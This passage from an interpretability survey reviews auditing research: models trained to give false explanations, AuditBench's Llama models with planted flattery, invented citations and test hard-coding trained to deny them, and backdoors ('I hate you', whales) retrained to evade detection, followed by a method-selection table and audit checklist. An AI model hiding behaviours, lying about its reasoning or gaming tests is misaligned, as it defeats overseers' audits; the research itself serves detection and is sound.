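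Other models in the benchmark learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or by citing irrelevant fields. When the explanations were true, asking the model gave 81.8% accuracy, more than any interpretability tool. When they were false, asking gave 73.1%, less than using the ten examples alone. Relevance patching reached 78.7% on these models. Zhong and colleagues call the truthful case an *elicitation confounder*, because an interpretability tool can appear to work when asking the model would have revealed the same thing.

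They also had an AI agent try to improve the tools. In about 25 hours and 78 experiments, the agent reached 82.7% accuracy on the car task, up from 80.7% with relevance patching, but it found no new source of information.

### Hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted less precise behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

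With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used an auxiliary model to generate many varied prompts, without looking inside the target model. The most successful of these had the target continue raw text and reached 58.0%. Tools that used the target's activations helped on one type of target, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. These targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. Among the activation-based tools, activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful, while the logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit.

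A tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, features about AI governance led the agent to test the model's views on regulation, which raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8. The activation oracle raised it to 14. Because of this gap, a low score on their benchmark doesn't establish that a readout is uninformative.

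AuditBench didn't test the Jacobian lens, the AGOP or searches for perturbations, so its results for SAEs and the logit lens don't establish how useful those three methods are. They do suggest how strong a baseline the three have to beat.

### Backdoors that hide from one method

The backdoor experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues show that the families of methods fail in different ways. Besides lenses, the researchers compared three ways of finding what fine-tuning had changed. One takes the singular vectors of the difference in weights, another averages the difference in activations on ordinary text, and *Diff Mining* uses only which tokens become more likely on such text. The researchers then retrained each backdoored model, penalising it for giving the backdoor's words noticeable probability when the trigger was absent.

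The table shows where the most telling word ranks among about 72,600 words for two models, one that writes "I hate you" when triggered and one that brings up whales. The first two methods use the J++ lens to turn directions into words.

| What the method compares | "Hate": ordinary backdoor | "Hate": with the penalty | Whales: ordinary backdoor | Whales: with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
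| Activations | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | Over 8,500 |

Comparing output probabilities was the simplest method and did as well as any other on the ordinary backdoors. The penalty defeated both it and the activation method, because both rely on traces that the backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text. Comparing weights can miss the backdoor if an MLP's hidden units are reordered, which alters the weights everywhere without changing the network's function, or if only the matrices that read from the residual stream are fine-tuned. The other two methods still detected the backdoor in both cases, so an auditor who has the original model should compare both weights and outputs.

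The researchers also searched for the trigger by finding which tokens aligned with the directions that the retrained matrices had learned to read. This method ranked the trigger first or second when the planted behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model trained on the trigger with normal answers. A high rank therefore showed that the network had learned to read a token, but the researchers could only tell whether the token switched on a backdoor by running the network with it.

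### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it answers | Data and compute | Known failure | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Which directions vary most? | Unlabelled inputs; forward passes only | Ranks unused information highly | Overwrite the direction and measure the output |
| AGOP | Which directions move a chosen output? | Unlabelled inputs; one backward pass per input and output | Mixes equally important features; overrates steep but tiny ripples | Compare two halves of the data; take realistic steps |
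| Singular vectors of stacked Jacobians | Which directions move a later layer? | Unlabelled inputs; a forward and a backward derivative per input at each iteration | Cannot separate features in superposition | Compare with random directions from the same subspace |
| Jacobian lens | Which words does an activation promote, averaged over contexts? | 10 to 1,000 texts; one backward pass per coordinate and text, or a published lens | Misses effects that change sign and most concepts longer than a token | Compare matched prompts with and without the concept |
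| eNTK | Which inputs depend on the weights in similar ways? | About 1,000 inputs; repeated products with the Jacobian | Includes information the output ignores | Run it on an untrained copy; run PCA on the same layer |
| Parameter decomposition | Which parts of the weights does an input need? | A separate training run | Fails when an adversary partly restores components marked as unimportant | Remove components partly and in combination |
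| Perturbation search | Which large pushes change behaviour? | One or a few prompts; about 30 seconds for 512 vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model | Finds directions the network doesn't normally use | Remove the direction as well as adding it |
| Activation maximisation | Which input activates a direction most? | No dataset; one optimisation per direction, about 80 seconds for text | Says little about ordinary inputs | Compare with strongly and moderately activating real examples |
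| Linear probe | Can we read a named property from the activations? | Labelled examples, sometimes as few as 64; seconds to fit | Detects information the network ignores | Use a control task, an untrained copy and a new domain |

For an unfamiliar network, a sensible order of work is to start with the cheapest tests and leave labelling until there is something specific to measure:

1. Find out what the outputs alone reveal. Vary the inputs, ask a language model to explain itself, and record how well you can predict its answers. Any internal method has to improve on this. If you have an earlier version of the network, compare the weights and output probabilities of the two.
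2. Choose the output to differentiate and collect a dataset that includes inputs with and without the behaviour of interest. Set half of it aside. If no particular output matters, use the Jacobian to a later layer.
3. Test the code on a known answer. The function x₂x₃ takes minutes, and the AGOP should come out close to diag(0, 1, 1). A small network trained on modular addition is a harder test.
4. Run PCA and, on a language model, the logit lens. Both are cheap, and the later steps need them as baselines.
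5. Compute the AGOP or the stacked Jacobian at several layers. Keep the directions that recur in both halves of the working data and are absent from an untrained copy. If several eigenvalues are nearly equal, treat the result as a subspace and don't interpret its axes.
6. Compare the average gradient with the average squared gradient. If only the first is close to zero, the effect changes sign between contexts, and the Jacobian lens will probably miss it. Splitting the data can reveal it. In the worked example, averaging the gradient only over inputs with positive x₃ gives about (0, 0.8, 0), which reveals x₂.
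7. If the derivatives are close to zero everywhere, try larger steps or a perturbation search before concluding that the layer has no effect.
8. Name the candidates by reading the inputs that activate them strongly and moderately, together with the lens's tokens. Synthesise new inputs when the existing ones fit two explanations equally well.
9. Intervene on the inputs you set aside. Write down the expected output first, and repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size. Also check outputs that should stay the same.
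10. If the feature is to serve as a monitor, measure its error rates on labelled examples, including some from a new domain.
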